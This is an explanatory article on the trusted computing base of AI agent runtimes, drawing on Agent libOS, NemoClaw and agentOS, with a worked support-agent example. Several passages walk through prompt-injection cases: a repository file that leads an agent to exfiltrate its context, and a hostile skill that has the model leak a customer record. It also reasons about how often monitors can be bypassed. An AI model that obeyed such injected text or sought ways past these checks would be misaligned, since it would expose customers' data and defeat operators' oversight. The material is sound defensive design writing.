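# The trusted computing base of an AI agent runtime, and how operators decide which startup modules to load

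## What a trusted computing base is and how an agent runtime is built

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is the set of components whose failure or malicious behavior could break the system's security. Components outside the set can crash, contain bugs or fall under an attacker's control without breaking the security guarantees. Operating system designers have used the idea since the 1970s, mainly to identify which parts of a system need the closest inspection.

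The idea of a TCB also applies to an agent runtime, the ordinary software around a language model that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. An agent may edit files, run shell commands and send data to remote services, often with nobody watching. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and starts the runtime, and is responsible for the software it loads. Some of that software becomes part of the TCB as soon as it is loaded, while the rest stays outside even if it misbehaves, and the operator needs to know which is which before loading anything.

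### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified work on the same computers, shared by users with different clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a panel of specialists thought this would require. The usual defence had been a barrier around the machine and its authorised users, which gives no protection against a malicious user who already has a legitimate account and can write programs.

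The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson also drew a consequence that matters a good deal for agent runtimes. If a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was a mainframe of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even while it was doing input and output on a user's behalf. One could reply that the operating system is itself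 the monitor. But then the monitor, with its supporting software, comes to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and nobody can check that completely. Testers had in fact broken into it several times. (Anderson did not think much of such tests as reassurance, either: when a team of testers finds no way in, the security of the system is simply unknown.)

The term "trusted computing base" (TCB) was in use by 1979, when G. H. Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation wrote a specification for one. It became standard through the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The department published the criteria on 15 August 1983 and adopted them as a formal standard, with a few changes, in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. The standard uses the term for the "security-relevant portions" of a system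 and requires protecting them against tampering and unauthorised change throughout the system's life (Department of Defense, 1985). A TCB can be a reference monitor small enough to verify. It can also be most or all of the operating system if security is spread that widely, in which case confidence has to rest mainly on testing.

*DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the editions, shows that the 1985 edition replaced "tamperproof" with "tamper resistant" in a requirement about design documents. The introduction to the new edition kept "tamperproof".

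*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives what is now the most quoted definition of a trusted computing base (TCB): a small amount of hardware and software "that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. Its examples show how a designer keeps the TCB small. Collecting the evidence for an access decision may involve searching databases and contacting distant servers, but a very simple algorithm can check whether the evidence suffices. Only that algorithm, with the encryption mechanism and keys it relies on, has to be in the TCB. Similarly, a digitally signed message can be stored on an untrusted disk because whoever controls the disk cannot forge the signature.

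They then qualified their definition, because the failure of a component outside the TCB can still affect security. A designer should aim for a "fail-secure" system, in which the failure of an untrusted component may cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but never to grant access it should have refused. An attacker who controls only untrusted parts may therefore still be able to stop an agent from working. Whether that counts as a breach depends on what the operator has promised, so a TCB is well defined only for a stated security property. A component that can only halt the agent is outside the TCB if the promise is that customer records never leave the company, but inside it if the promise is that the agent answers within a minute.

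The Orange Book's 1985 glossary defines the TCB as the totality of protection mechanisms, the components responsible for enforcing a policy. Read literally, this excludes a plugin that formats dates, because the plugin enforces nothing. But if the plugin runs in the same process as the permission check and could overwrite it, security depends on the plugin, and the 1992 definition includes it. (The Orange Book's own commentary comes close to this view, since it calls for a TCB designed so that nothing outside it needs to be trusted to maintain protection.) The 1992 definition, which is based on dependency, is safer for agent runtimes. Under it, the TCB is every component whose failure or malice could break a stated security property. The glossary usefully adds that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right settings, since even a perfect permission check protects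 very little if the permission list is careless.

### Trusted and trustworthy

A component is trusted if the system's security depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. A component is trustworthy if there is good reason to think it will not fail.

For example, someone who installs a third-party phone keyboard will type passwords on it, so the secrecy of those passwords depends on the app. The app is trusted as soon as they start typing, even if they have never heard of the company behind it. Judging whether it is trustworthy takes evidence, such as who wrote it, what the code does, and whether it sends anything over the network. The user can look for that evidence or depend less on the app, for instance by letting a password manager fill in passwords without the keyboard. Operators of agent runtimes can likewise look for reasons to trust a component or arrange the system so that they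 don't have to trust it.

### One request through a runtime

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a research runtime from Tsinghua University that treats each agent as something like an operating-system process, with its own identity, memory and permissions. Its governing principle is that an agent may change what it can ask for, but doing so does not change what it is authorised to affect.

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's open-source stack for running the OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox. The sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent as a whole can reach.

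Rivet's agentOS is an open-source runtime that developers embed as a library in their programs. It runs agents in lightweight virtual machines built on WebAssembly and on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome.

Agent libOS is the easiest of these to trace a request through, because Zhang describes the path in detail. Suppose an operator wants an agent to read a bug report and write a summary to a file.

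Before the agent starts, the operator (Zhang's term for the operator's side is the Host) sets the remote addresses, login credentials and model settings, and selects any startup modules. The model cannot change these choices. A startup module is Python code that the runtime loads into its own process before any agent runs, and it can add tools, startup routines and connections to outside services. Zhang states that such modules enlarge the trusted computing base (TCB), although loading one does not by itself give any agent a permission.

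Agent libOS uses a cryptographic hash to check that the module it is loading is the one the operator chose and not an altered copy. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An operator who has recorded a module's hash can therefore detect any later change to the code that the hash covers, but the hash doesn't show whether the original code was good or malicious.

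Once the runtime is open, it starts work on the bug report by assembling a prompt from the standing instructions, the task, relevant items from the agent's memory and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is a function that the model can call by name, such as one that reads a file or runs a test. The prompt may also include a skill, which is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads to learn a task. Activating a skill in Agent libOS can make more of the built-in tools visible to the model, but it doesn't grant any of the permissions those tools require.

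The runtime sends the prompt to the model and gets text back. In the example, the text contains the name of the file-writing tool and its arguments, a file name and the summary. No file has changed yet. The model may also write code, including new tools for its own use. Agent libOS runs such tools as TypeScript under Deno, a program separate from the Python runtime. These tools can reach the runtime's resources only by sending the runtime a message. The runtime checks the message's form and passes it to the same internal managers that serve the Python tools.

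The runtime looks up the requested tool in the table of tools that this agent process may call, and the tool passes the request on to the enforcement point. This is the place next to the resource where the runtime checks a request before it takes effect. Zhang writes the intended check as a conjunction, for a process *p* and a request *r*:

$$\mathrm{OpAdmit}(p,r) \equiv \mathrm{live}(p) \land \mathrm{cap}(C_p,r) \land \mathrm{ceiling}(M_p,r) \land \mathrm{policyOrHuman}(p,r) \land \mathrm{budget}(p,r) \land \mathrm{primitive}(r)$$

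The runtime allows a request when the process is alive, one of its capabilities *C* covers the request, the request stays under any limit *M* that the operator has set for the current task, a fixed policy or a person approves, enough budget remains, and the request goes through one of the runtime's own typed operations. Every condition must hold, so if the agent has no capability for a file, a person cannot grant access by clicking "approve".

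In computer security, a capability is traditionally an unforgeable ticket whose holder may use a particular resource. In Agent libOS, it is a record that controls whether one agent process may perform named operations on a named resource. The record can allow an operation, refuse it or require that a person be asked first, and it can carry an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. An explicit refusal overrides a permission. An agent that starts a child agent can pass on no more authority than it has. The runtime stores these records itself, so a model cannot create one by convincingly claiming to have permission.

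The runtime performs an additional check on requests that send data out. It labels data by sensitivity and origin, and compares those labels with what the operator has cleared the recipient to receive. An agent with full authority to publish to a code repository may still be unable to publish a file that contains a secret.

Where a runtime places a check matters as much as what it checks. Many agent systems put a confirmation step in a wrapper around the tool, but Zhang objects that this leaves other routes to the same resource unguarded. He gives the example of Git, the version-control program. Its command line accepts so many options, configuration settings and helper programs that a model free to supply any arguments can indirectly choose code to execute, even if a wrapper blocks the obviously dangerous option. Agent libOS instead offers the model a fixed set of typed Git operations. This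 design follows Anderson's requirement that the check run on every access. It falls short of his requirement that the trusted mechanism be small enough to analyse completely, because Zhang's list of trusted components includes the Python interpreter and the host operating system, which are too large for that.

Once a request passes, a provider carries it out. Providers are the components that produce effects for the runtime, such as file access, a shell, a remote service or a model API. Before calling a provider, Agent libOS records the planned action and reserves any limited-use permission involved. Immediately before the call, it checks again that nothing relevant has changed. Afterwards it classes the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. The outcome is unknown when, for example, a crash during file creation leaves it unclear whether the file exists. The runtime does not blindly repeat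 an action whose outcome is unknown, because repeating a payment, for example, could charge the customer twice.

### Text as a way in

The result goes back to the model as part of the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. Prompt injection can enter through this return path. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of a bug report as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell commands from material to read. Anyone who can write the bug report can therefore include instructions that the model may follow. In Zhang's example, a repository file directs an agent to activate a "debugging" skill, register a tool the agent has made, send its context to a remote address and save the result in a reusable image, so that later agents start from it. Each step might look reasonable to someone approving actions one at a time.

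Agent libOS does not claim to prevent this. Zhang does not assume that the model will recognise a malicious instruction, and assumes the adversary can fully control the model's output, retrieved documents, tool results, skill text, generated code and replies from remote services. The adversary may also know the names of tools, files and endpoints, so security cannot depend on keeping them secret. The runtime treats a harmful request the same way whether it comes from an injected instruction or from the model's own error.

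Zhang sets the boundary of the trusted computing base (TCB) at the host machine. An administrator with direct access to the database is part of the TCB because they can alter the runtime's records. Someone who controls the host can rewrite the permission check, and nothing inside the runtime could stop them.

For an operator choosing startup modules, this adversary is slightly too narrow. Zhang treats accepted modules as trusted, which is consistent, but the operator must then decide whether a module's author is hostile before Zhang's threat model applies. The adversary to plan for is someone who can write text that the language model reads, or supply a skill or a module, but who does not already control the host. In 1972, Anderson's panel worried about the same adversary, a programmer who leaves a hidden "trap door" in the operating system during development or routine maintenance. Its remedy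 was to have security-cleared staff write the critical parts in a secure environment, which is seldom an option for an operator who downloads a module from a public repository.

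## Working out which components must be trusted

An operator can work out the trusted computing base of an agent runtime in four steps:

1. State the security property precisely enough that an observer could tell when it has failed.
2. List every component that can run code, change configuration or approve an action.
3. Ask of each component whether the property could fail if that component behaved as badly as possible.
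4. If it could, record what the system trusts the component to do, and no more.

A module belongs on the list of trusted components if its bad behaviour could break the runtime's security, however unlikely that behaviour is. An operator who thinks a module's author is honest still lists the module, because honest authors write bugs and lose control of their accounts. Whether there are good reasons to trust the author is a separate question that is easier to answer once the list exists.

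Most of the difficulty lies in stating which security property the trusted components must protect. Published lists of these components disagree, partly because many are written for "security" in general. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the store of secrets and the search index over a company's private documents, along with the sandboxes and brokers that run tools. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) excludes the model and the retrieval system, and includes only the components that enforce, mediate and audit. Each list can be right for a different property. For example, someone who tampers with the search index can make the agent give customers wrong answers, but cannot use the index to get past a permission check on a file.

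Small changes in how a guarantee is worded can also change which components must be trusted. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's actions at the edge of a sandbox until a monitor releases them. The system guarantees that every effect leaving the sandbox goes through the monitor, whatever the monitor decides. A bad policy would let harmful actions out without breaking that guarantee, so the policy is not part of the trusted computing base. The policy would have to be included if the system guaranteed that no harmful action gets out.

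Writing the property down can also reveal components that a general list would omit. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, lists the trusted components for one integrity property in a single-user system. The list includes the channel that distinguishes text the user typed from text they pasted, because an attacker may have written the pasted text. A system that serves more than one user needs a longer list.

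The inventory has to cover things that run no code, such as a settings file or an employee who can approve actions. It also has to include each component's dependencies. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that intercepts agents' tool calls, trusts its own decision component, and therefore also the parts of the host that deliver tool calls and approvals to it. The paper notes that leaving the surrounding software off the list does not remove the dependency. So for each listed component, the operator adds whatever it relies on, and repeats this until nothing new turns up.

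How much damage a component can do depends on where it runs. Code in the runtime's own process can do anything that process can do, while the same code in a separate program, under an account that cannot write to most of the disk, can do much less. Components can also cause harm together that neither could cause alone. A program that reads customer records but has no network access cannot leak them, and neither can a program that has network access but never receives a record. If one supplier wrote both programs and they share a folder, together they can leak every record the first one reads. It is therefore safest to treat components from the same supplier as one component when deciding which must be trusted.

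### Agent libOS, item by item

Agent libOS promises, roughly, that no agent affects a resource beyond what the operator has authorised. Zhang lists the components that must be trusted for this to hold, from the runtime's own code down to the operating system, and trusts each only as far as its role requires.

The runtime managers are the Python components that keep track of agent processes, capabilities, tools, checkpoints and audit records. A small error in one of them is enough to break the runtime's security guarantee. For example, a capability for the folder `src` must not cover a neighbouring folder called `src2`, but a manager that checked only whether a folder's name began with `src` would let an agent write to both.

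Host-side composition code implements the operator's choices by building the managers and connecting them to the providers and remote addresses. If this code registered an attacker's server under the name of the company's repository, the data would go to the attacker even if every later check worked correctly.

An issuer of authority is anyone or anything that can create a capability or pass one on. Agent libOS limits who may do this, but an issuer with broad authority can still give an agent write access to a payroll folder, and the enforcement point will allow the access because the grant is valid.

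The human is a trusted component only when approving requests. Zhang describes an approval request that shows the agent process making it, the operation, the exact file, the number of bytes and a preview. The ordinary approval route cannot grant write access to the whole filesystem or permission to run any shell command. A tired approver using this route can therefore let an agent overwrite the wrong file, but can't give it control of the machine.

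Providers must be trusted because they act after the permission check. A faulty file provider could receive permission to write to one path and then write to another. A provider's policy matters as much as its code. Zhang points out that the typed Git operations do not stop a separately authorised interpreter or native program from running Git with the full authority of the host user's account. An operator who lets agents run arbitrary Python scripts through the shell therefore loses most of the protection those operations provide.

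Accepted startup modules run in the same interpreter as the permission checks, so capabilities do not restrict them. The list of trusted components also includes the modules' source-identity bindings, which link each acceptance to the exact code it covers. If a binding is wrong, the runtime loads different code from what the operator accepted.

The last items are the Python interpreter, which executes every check; the database, which stores the capabilities; and the operating system, which controls the memory and files of both. Assuming that these components work means trusting them, although an earlier version of the paper set them apart from the trusted components and assumed that they provide their "usual engineering guarantees". It made the same assumption about Deno, the program that confines the tools an agent writes for itself. An operator who lets agents write tools should list Deno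 too, because if its confinement failed, a generated tool could write to the disk without sending the runtime a message.

### Items that are easy to miss

The database administrator is easy to overlook because in many installations nobody has that title. Agent libOS uses SQLite by default, which keeps the database in an ordinary file. Any person or program that can write to that file is then an administrator, including a cleanup script running under the same account. With PostgreSQL, which is optional, the database is a separate server, and its administrators may work in a different department from the people who run the agents. In either case, someone who edits a row in the capabilities table creates a permission that no issuer granted.

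Zhang describes the graphical interface as a supervision surface that adds no new authority boundary, but it can start agents, answer approval requests and register new agent images, and some of its requests run with administrator rights. It is built with Electron, a framework that packages a web browser as a desktop program, so it includes the browser and third-party packages. The runtime rejects high-risk requests from the interface unless they are marked as confirmed by a person, but a hostile package inside the interface could add that mark itself. Zhang therefore counts the interface and its dependencies as trusted.

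Local MCP servers are the third case. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to call outside tools, and an MCP server is often a small program that the runtime starts on the same machine and communicates with through standard input and output. Agent libOS checks every call it sends to such a server but does not confine the server itself, which runs as native code under the host's account and can open files or network connections without going through the runtime.

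The settings that determine where Python looks for code are less visible than other components, but they and everyone who can edit them must also be trusted. When the interpreter starts, it builds its list of folders to search from environment settings, build parameters and configuration files, according to PyMOTW's *Runtime Features*. Someone who can change those settings may be able to substitute their own file for a library that the runtime imports, without changing the runtime or any module.

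### Where NemoClaw and agentOS draw the line

NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control* covers only how NemoClaw restarts the agent's services and raises or lowers Shields, the controls that tighten or relax the agent's network policy and configuration. For these operations, NVIDIA trusts the operator, the NemoClaw command line on the host, the control plane that manages the sandboxes, the container runtime, and the immutable contents of the image a sandbox starts from. It does not trust the agent process, any configuration or state the agent can write, mutable environment variables, status files from the sandbox user, or network responses.

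Because of that division, a changeable file, a process number or a command line never grants authority by itself, a rule that applies well beyond NemoClaw. If a status file records a service restart, the trusted side still checks which process is running, who owns it and whether it is the same process as before. If the check fails or is inconclusive, the operation stops without reporting success. For the same reason, NemoClaw clears environment variables that could inject code before it restarts a service with root privileges.

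NVIDIA also documents what it trusts each component to do, in a format that is a good model for an operator's own records. Each entry lists the component's privileges, the input it may rely on and its security responsibility. In current images, for example, root owns the script that locks the agent's state folder, and only root can run it. The script accepts fixed paths and a limited set of actions, and it is responsible for changing the folder's permissions and verifying the result. Its entry doesn't include choosing network addresses, so a reviewer who found the script doing so would know something was wrong.

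Changes to a trusted component, or to a rule it must maintain, need what NVIDIA calls sensitive-path review before they are merged. They also need targeted regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. Even if the build succeeds, reviewers must examine privileges, process identification, rollback and behaviour on failure. They must also review the list of trusted components again when a helper program, the permissions on it, or a test-only hook changes.

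The page includes conditions for removing trusted components. NemoClaw keeps a parser for JSON5, a looser form of the JSON data format, because existing configuration files may contain comments or trailing commas. NVIDIA will remove the parser's role in restarts once every supported configuration is certain to be strict JSON. Few lists of trusted components include such conditions, and without them compatibility code tends to stay permanently.

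NVIDIA's list depends on how NemoClaw is set up, since in one arrangement the agent shares a user account with the process that supervises it. The list includes only components that can interfere with these operations. It omits the company that hosts the language model, which can't interfere with them but does see the agent's prompts, so an operator worried about confidentiality can't simply copy the list.

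agentOS has a simpler boundary. Rivet's *Security Model* divides the system into three parts. The host application is the developer's own program, which chooses the permissions, credentials and software sources. The sidecar, with its kernel and virtual filesystem, enforces those choices. The executor runs the agent's code and any third-party packages, and Rivet assumes that everything in it is hostile.

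An earlier, longer version of Rivet's *Security Model* describes both the host application and the sidecar as trusted, but uses the term "trusted computing base" only for the sidecar. That suits Rivet because the same page defines which flaws count as bugs in agentOS. It counts code getting past a network rule as a bug, but treats a careless rule as the developer's own misconfiguration. An operator's records can leak through either, so the operator's list of trusted components must include the host application and its settings.

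The trusted components include functions the developer exposes to the agent. The agent can call such a function only by name and gets back only what it returns, but the function runs with the host's privileges. If it accepts any file name and returns the file's contents, the virtual machine around the agent doesn't protect the host's files.

agentOS and Agent libOS differ most clearly in how they treat downloaded software. In agentOS, a package's source address is trusted configuration, but the downloaded bytes are treated as hostile and run in the executor. The operator has to choose packages with some care, but a malicious one is still subject to the sidecar's checks. In Agent libOS, the bytes of a startup module become part of the trusted computing base.

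### A support agent and two properties

Suppose a company runs an agent that answers customers' emails. The runtime resembles Agent libOS and runs on the company's own Linux server. For each email, the runtime starts a fresh agent process, lets that process look up only the sender's record, and sends the reply only to the address in the record. The agent drafts replies in a workspace folder. It has no web access, and it can forward a message to an outside repair firm only after a supervisor has read the full text and approved it. An outside company hosts the language model.

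The operator wants two properties to hold. First, nothing the agent does or requests changes a file on the server outside the agent's workspace. Second, no customer records reach outsiders.

The second property, taken literally, fails on the first email, because the runtime puts the customer's record into the prompt and sends it to the model's hosting company. The operator has to either run the model in-house or define who counts as an outsider. Suppose the operator specifies that a record may reach only the company's staff, the customer it concerns, and the service providers the company has named in its contracts. The repair firm isn't one of those providers, so it may receive a description of the fault but not the record.

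| Component | "Never writes outside its workspace" | "Customer records reach no outsider" |
|---|---|---|
| Linux and the server's administrators | Inside: they control every file | Inside: they can read and copy everything |
| Python, the runtime managers and the file provider | Inside: they check and perform each write | Inside: they check each recipient |
| Startup module for the ticketing system | Inside: it could overwrite the permission check | Inside: it could read prompts and send them anywhere |
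| Runtime database and its administrator | Inside: it holds the file permissions | Inside: it also holds saved prompts |
| Local MCP server that looks up customers | Inside: it can write wherever the runtime's account can | Inside: it reads the records and can open connections |
| Supervision screen and its dependencies | Inside: it can change what agents may do | Inside: it displays messages and sends approvals |
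| Nightly backup service | Outside, unless the operator restores from it | Inside: it receives copies of the saved prompts |
| Sensitivity labels and list of cleared recipients | Outside: file permissions don't use them | Inside: they decide which data may leave |
| Supervisor who approves forwarding | Outside: can approve messages but not file access | Inside: could approve a message containing a record |
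| Customer database and its administrators | Outside: the database only returns text | Inside: it holds the records |
| Model's hosting company | Outside: it can only return requests, which the runtime checks | Inside: it receives the prompts |
| Outside mail service | Outside: it only carries messages | Inside: it carries replies that quote records |
| Skills, and whatever the model writes | Outside: the runtime checks the resulting requests | Outside: the runtime or the supervisor controls the recipient |

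The base for the first property includes six of the thirteen entries, or seven if the operator ever restores from a backup, since an altered backup could bring back altered permissions. The base for the second property includes twelve, because any component that sees a record can pass it on, whereas a write has to go through a few places on one machine.

At worst, the hosting company could ignore the model and send back any text it liked, including a request to overwrite the server's password file. Zhang already allows for this by letting the adversary control the model's output completely. The runtime would look for a capability covering the password file, find none and refuse, so the workspace is safe however the hosting company behaves.

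Customer records are different because the hosting company already has the prompt and doesn't need to ask the runtime for anything. Agent libOS can check beforehand whether the data may go to that recipient, but once a model provider has received the data, what it stores or forwards is outside Zhang's threat model. Assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract, an audit or the provider's record on retention. These are reasons to think the provider trustworthy, but they don't remove the need to trust it.

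Running the model in-house would replace the hosting provider on the list with the model-serving software and its administrators. The list would be no shorter, but the change may well be an improvement, because the company already trusts its own administrators with the customer database.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) always includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the monitor in the trusted computing base. It adds security labels, and the mechanism that propagates them, when a system uses labels to control where information goes. The labels must then be trusted, even though they look like harmless data, because if someone relabels a customer record as public, the check on outgoing data will run correctly and let the record through.

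The operator has to check the default settings for saved prompts. Agent libOS, at least in the earlier version Zhang describes, saves the full text of prompts and replies unless the operator turns this off, so that developers can use it to train better agents. With that setting on, the database administrator and the backup service can read any customer records in the saved text, even if neither has access to the customer database.

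The table also shows where a design change would help. If the operator runs the MCP server under its own account and lets it write only to its own folder, the server can no longer break the first property by itself. It remains in the trusted computing base for the second property because it still reads the records. Blocking its network connections would make a leak harder, but the server could still include one customer's record in the answer to a query about another.

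### Size and power

A short list of trusted components is easier to inspect, but its length depends on how someone groups the components. *Kairos* lists three: the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. The host includes an entire operating system, so a list with thirty entries could cover far less code.

*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, describes its many trusted components. These are distributed services, modules inside the operating system's kernel, cryptographic code and language models that classify text. The designers have not yet minimised this set. They ask whether simpler fixed checks would be expressive enough to replace the language model that validates actions, and the same sort of question is right for every trusted component.

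Even an accurate measure of size would not show how much each component can do. In the support agent's table, the supervisor and the startup module each have one row, and both are inside the base for customer records. At worst, the supervisor can forward messages one at a time, and each approval leaves a record. The module could copy every saved prompt as soon as it loads and then delete the evidence. An operator with a week for security work should spend most of it on the module. It helps to write beside each entry the worst thing the component could do, how quickly, and whether anyone would notice.

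Published lists of trusted components disagree about checks that rely on a language model. *AgentKernel* counts its classifiers as trusted, since their decisions affect what reaches the agent and what the agent may do. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* leaves classifiers outside the trusted computing base, while granting that some decisions, such as whether a document is sensitive, may depend on them. The fixed machinery then enforces the classifier's decision. Under a definition based on dependency, *AgentKernel* is right, because if a classifier alone decides whether an outgoing message contains a customer record, the promise about customer records depends on that classifier.

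And it is a weak thing to depend on. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves an attacker the other 1%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than that.

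A classifier is much less dangerous if it cannot authorise actions. Zhang lets classifiers only veto an action or pass it to a person. If such a classifier fails completely, the capabilities and the recipient checks still apply, and the worst it can do is block legitimate work. Lampson and colleagues recommended this fail-secure arrangement. It keeps the classifier out of the trusted computing base for both of the support agent's properties, provided the other checks are enough to enforce them without it.

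An inventory can't include a route that nobody knew about. *Kairos* explicitly assumes that the channels it monitors are the agent's only connections to the outside. An operator who writes that the support agent has no web access makes the same assumption, and can test it by trying to open a connection from inside the agent's sandbox. If the connection succeeds, the table is wrong and needs a row for whatever opened the route.

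## Why model outputs, generated code and skills are left out

The last row of the support agent's table lists skills and everything the model writes as outside the trusted computing base for both properties. Neither guarantee depends on them, even though the agent can't do anything useful without them. A guarantee that did would be weak, because outsiders can influence what they contain, they change after review, and nobody knows how to verify in advance what they will do.

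### Why no guarantee can rest on them

Whoever writes text that the model reads can influence what the model writes next, including any code. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a malicious skill in a public registry, another who plants instructions in a document that an honest skill has the agent summarise, and an agent that may itself write a harmful skill, by mistake or under an attacker's influence, and then use it. The effects on the operator are the same even if nobody intended harm.

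Reviewing skills protects the operator only until a skill changes or a new one is added. Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, watches its skill folders and picks up edits within the running session, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. For users signed in with a claude.ai account, it also loads the skills enabled there and checks for changes about every ten minutes during the session. The model can add skills too. When it runs the built-in `/verify` skill and has to work out how to build and launch a program, it records the steps in a new skill file for later sessions. Metere's stricter design requires approval for an agent's edit to a loaded skill, and fresh verification of the edited version before the next session.

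Models are no more stable. *GoEx* (Patil and colleagues, 2024) presents a runtime for carrying out actions that a language model proposes, and points out that a company hosting a model may change it at any time. Running the model in-house doesn't solve the problem, because its outputs are too unpredictable for a fixed set of tests to cover. Models have improved a good deal since then, but a lower average error rate gives limited protection against someone searching for an input that fails.

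Metere argues that a digital signature shows only that somebody endorsed a skill at some point, not that the skill behaves as described. His scheme includes a level for skills with a machine-checked proof that they stay within their declared permissions, but he calls that level aspirational. Skills are hard to verify partly because they are mostly prose. A reviewer can work out what a line of Python does, but "tidy up any files you no longer need" has no fixed effect until a model reads it during a particular task. Metere thinks review and testing can justify fewer approval prompts for a skill, but an operator who relies on them is trusting the reviewers and the tests.

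Trusting these components would therefore be unwise, but a particular runtime may still do so. To check, the operator has to ask whether a hostile version of a component could do more than its permissions allow. If it could, that component is part of the trusted computing base, regardless of how it is documented.

Leaving the model, its code and its skills out of the trusted computing base lets the operator keep using them while assuming that each could be malicious. Patil and colleagues note that giving a model no credentials could make it safe, but would also make it less useful.

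### Seeing a tool and having permission to use it

Agent libOS separates the tools that an agent process can call from those it describes to the model in the prompt. It may describe far fewer tools than the process can call, because long descriptions take up space and cost money. Activating a skill can add more descriptions. If a runtime treated every visible tool as permitted, a skill that revealed a tool for deleting folders would also give the agent the power to delete them.

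In Agent libOS, neither list grants any power over a resource, because the enforcement point applies the same checks to every tool. Hiding a tool from the model saves space, but neither hiding nor showing it affects security in itself.

### A hostile skill's request, check by check

Suppose the support agent has a skill for writing to the outside repair firm. An attacker who can read the firm's inbox has added a line to the skill that instructs the model to copy the customer's full record under the heading "technical details". The model follows the instruction and calls the forwarding tool with a message that contains the record.

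The runtime applies the six conditions of its admission rule.

The agent process must be alive, and it is, because the agent is still working on this customer's email.

The process must hold a capability that covers the request. The operator has given it one for sending messages to the repair firm. If the attacker's line had contained some other address, the runtime would have found no capability for it and refused the request.

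The request must also fall under the ceiling for the current task. A process may hold broader capabilities than the task needs, and the ceiling limits which of them it can use. The task here is answering customers' emails, which includes reporting faults to the firm, so the request meets this condition too.

A fixed policy or a person must approve the operation. Here the operator's policy permits repair requests in general.

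The request must fit the budget, which one short message easily does. Agent libOS counts resources including tool calls, model calls, bytes, processor time and memory, and charges them to the process and all its ancestors. An agent therefore can't get a fresh budget by starting child agents.

Finally, the request must use one of the runtime's own typed operations. The forwarding tool does this by calling a method that the operator registered for the firm, with the address and credentials fixed. The model supplies only the message. If the skill had called for a shell command to send the record, the agent would have needed a separate shell capability, which it doesn't have.

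So the hostile request satisfies all six conditions. This isn't a fault in the rule, because the operator wants the agent to write to the repair firm. The harm is in the message's contents, which the separate check on outgoing data examines.

When the runtime combines labelled data, the result gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust of any input. If an agent's prompt contains a customer's record, every message the model writes from that prompt carries the record's sensitivity. The runtime doesn't check whether the model used the record.

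By default, a recipient who isn't on the operator's list may receive only data of normal sensitivity, and the model can't change this by describing the recipient as trusted. Every recipient of a message has to pass this check, so a hidden copy to another address would fail.

The operator allows the repair firm to receive sensitive text only when a person releases it. The supervisor therefore sees the full message, notices the record under "technical details" and refuses. If she had approved, that process could have sent that exact message to that recipient once, before a deadline. The runtime stores a hash of the message with the release, so the agent couldn't use the release to send an altered version.

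A supervisor who approved the message without reading it would let the record out, so the earlier table puts the supervisor inside the base for customer records. The skill is outside it because even a hostile skill cannot leak the record if the trusted components work correctly, which includes the supervisor reading the message.

The cautious labels make her job harder because an honest message about a broken hinge gets the same sensitivity label as one that contains the whole record, so she has to read both. Zhang contrasts this with research systems that can use less restrictive labels because they identify which inputs influenced an output and regenerate it from less material. Such a system would probably interrupt her less often, but Agent libOS keeps the stricter rule.

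An operator can also set a minimum level of trust for the data behind an operation, and no approval can waive that minimum. This wouldn't help much here, because a minimum high enough to reject the skill's text would presumably reject the customer's email as well, and the agent could then never report a fault.

Leaving aside some conditions about record-keeping, the two checks combine as follows for a process *p* and a request *r*:

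$$\mathrm{dispatch}(p,r) \Rightarrow \mathrm{OpAdmit}(p,r) \land \bigl(\lnot\,\mathrm{egress}(r) \lor \mathrm{FlowAdmit}(p,r,x_r,s_r)\bigr)$$

The runtime hands a request to a provider only if the request meets the six conditions and either sends no data out (no "egress") or passes the information-flow check for its data *x* and recipient *s*. The formula doesn't include the skill that suggested the request or the model's reasons for making it. Both are left out of the trusted computing base because the decision doesn't depend on either being trustworthy. The rule covers only requests that go through the runtime.

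### Skills, generated code and model output

A skill in Agent libOS is a declarative package that contains instructions and may also include code for new tools and a list of built-in tools to show the model. The operator's rules determine which skills an agent may activate. Activation grants no permissions, so a skill can at worst give the agent a bad plan and better tools for proposing bad requests.

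Generated code needs more containment, because a program can act without waiting for the model's next reply. The runtime rejects TypeScript that imports other modules, either at the start or while running. A supervising program tracks every process the code starts and the resources those processes use. The code can enter the runtime only through a function called `libos.syscall`, where the conditions on the repair message would also apply.

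Zhang describes the restrictions as defence in depth. He says they do not prove that arbitrary TypeScript stays confined, and are not a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel. Generated code can be left out of the trusted computing base only because the base includes Deno and the supervising program. An operator who wants stronger isolation can run the code in a container or a virtual machine.

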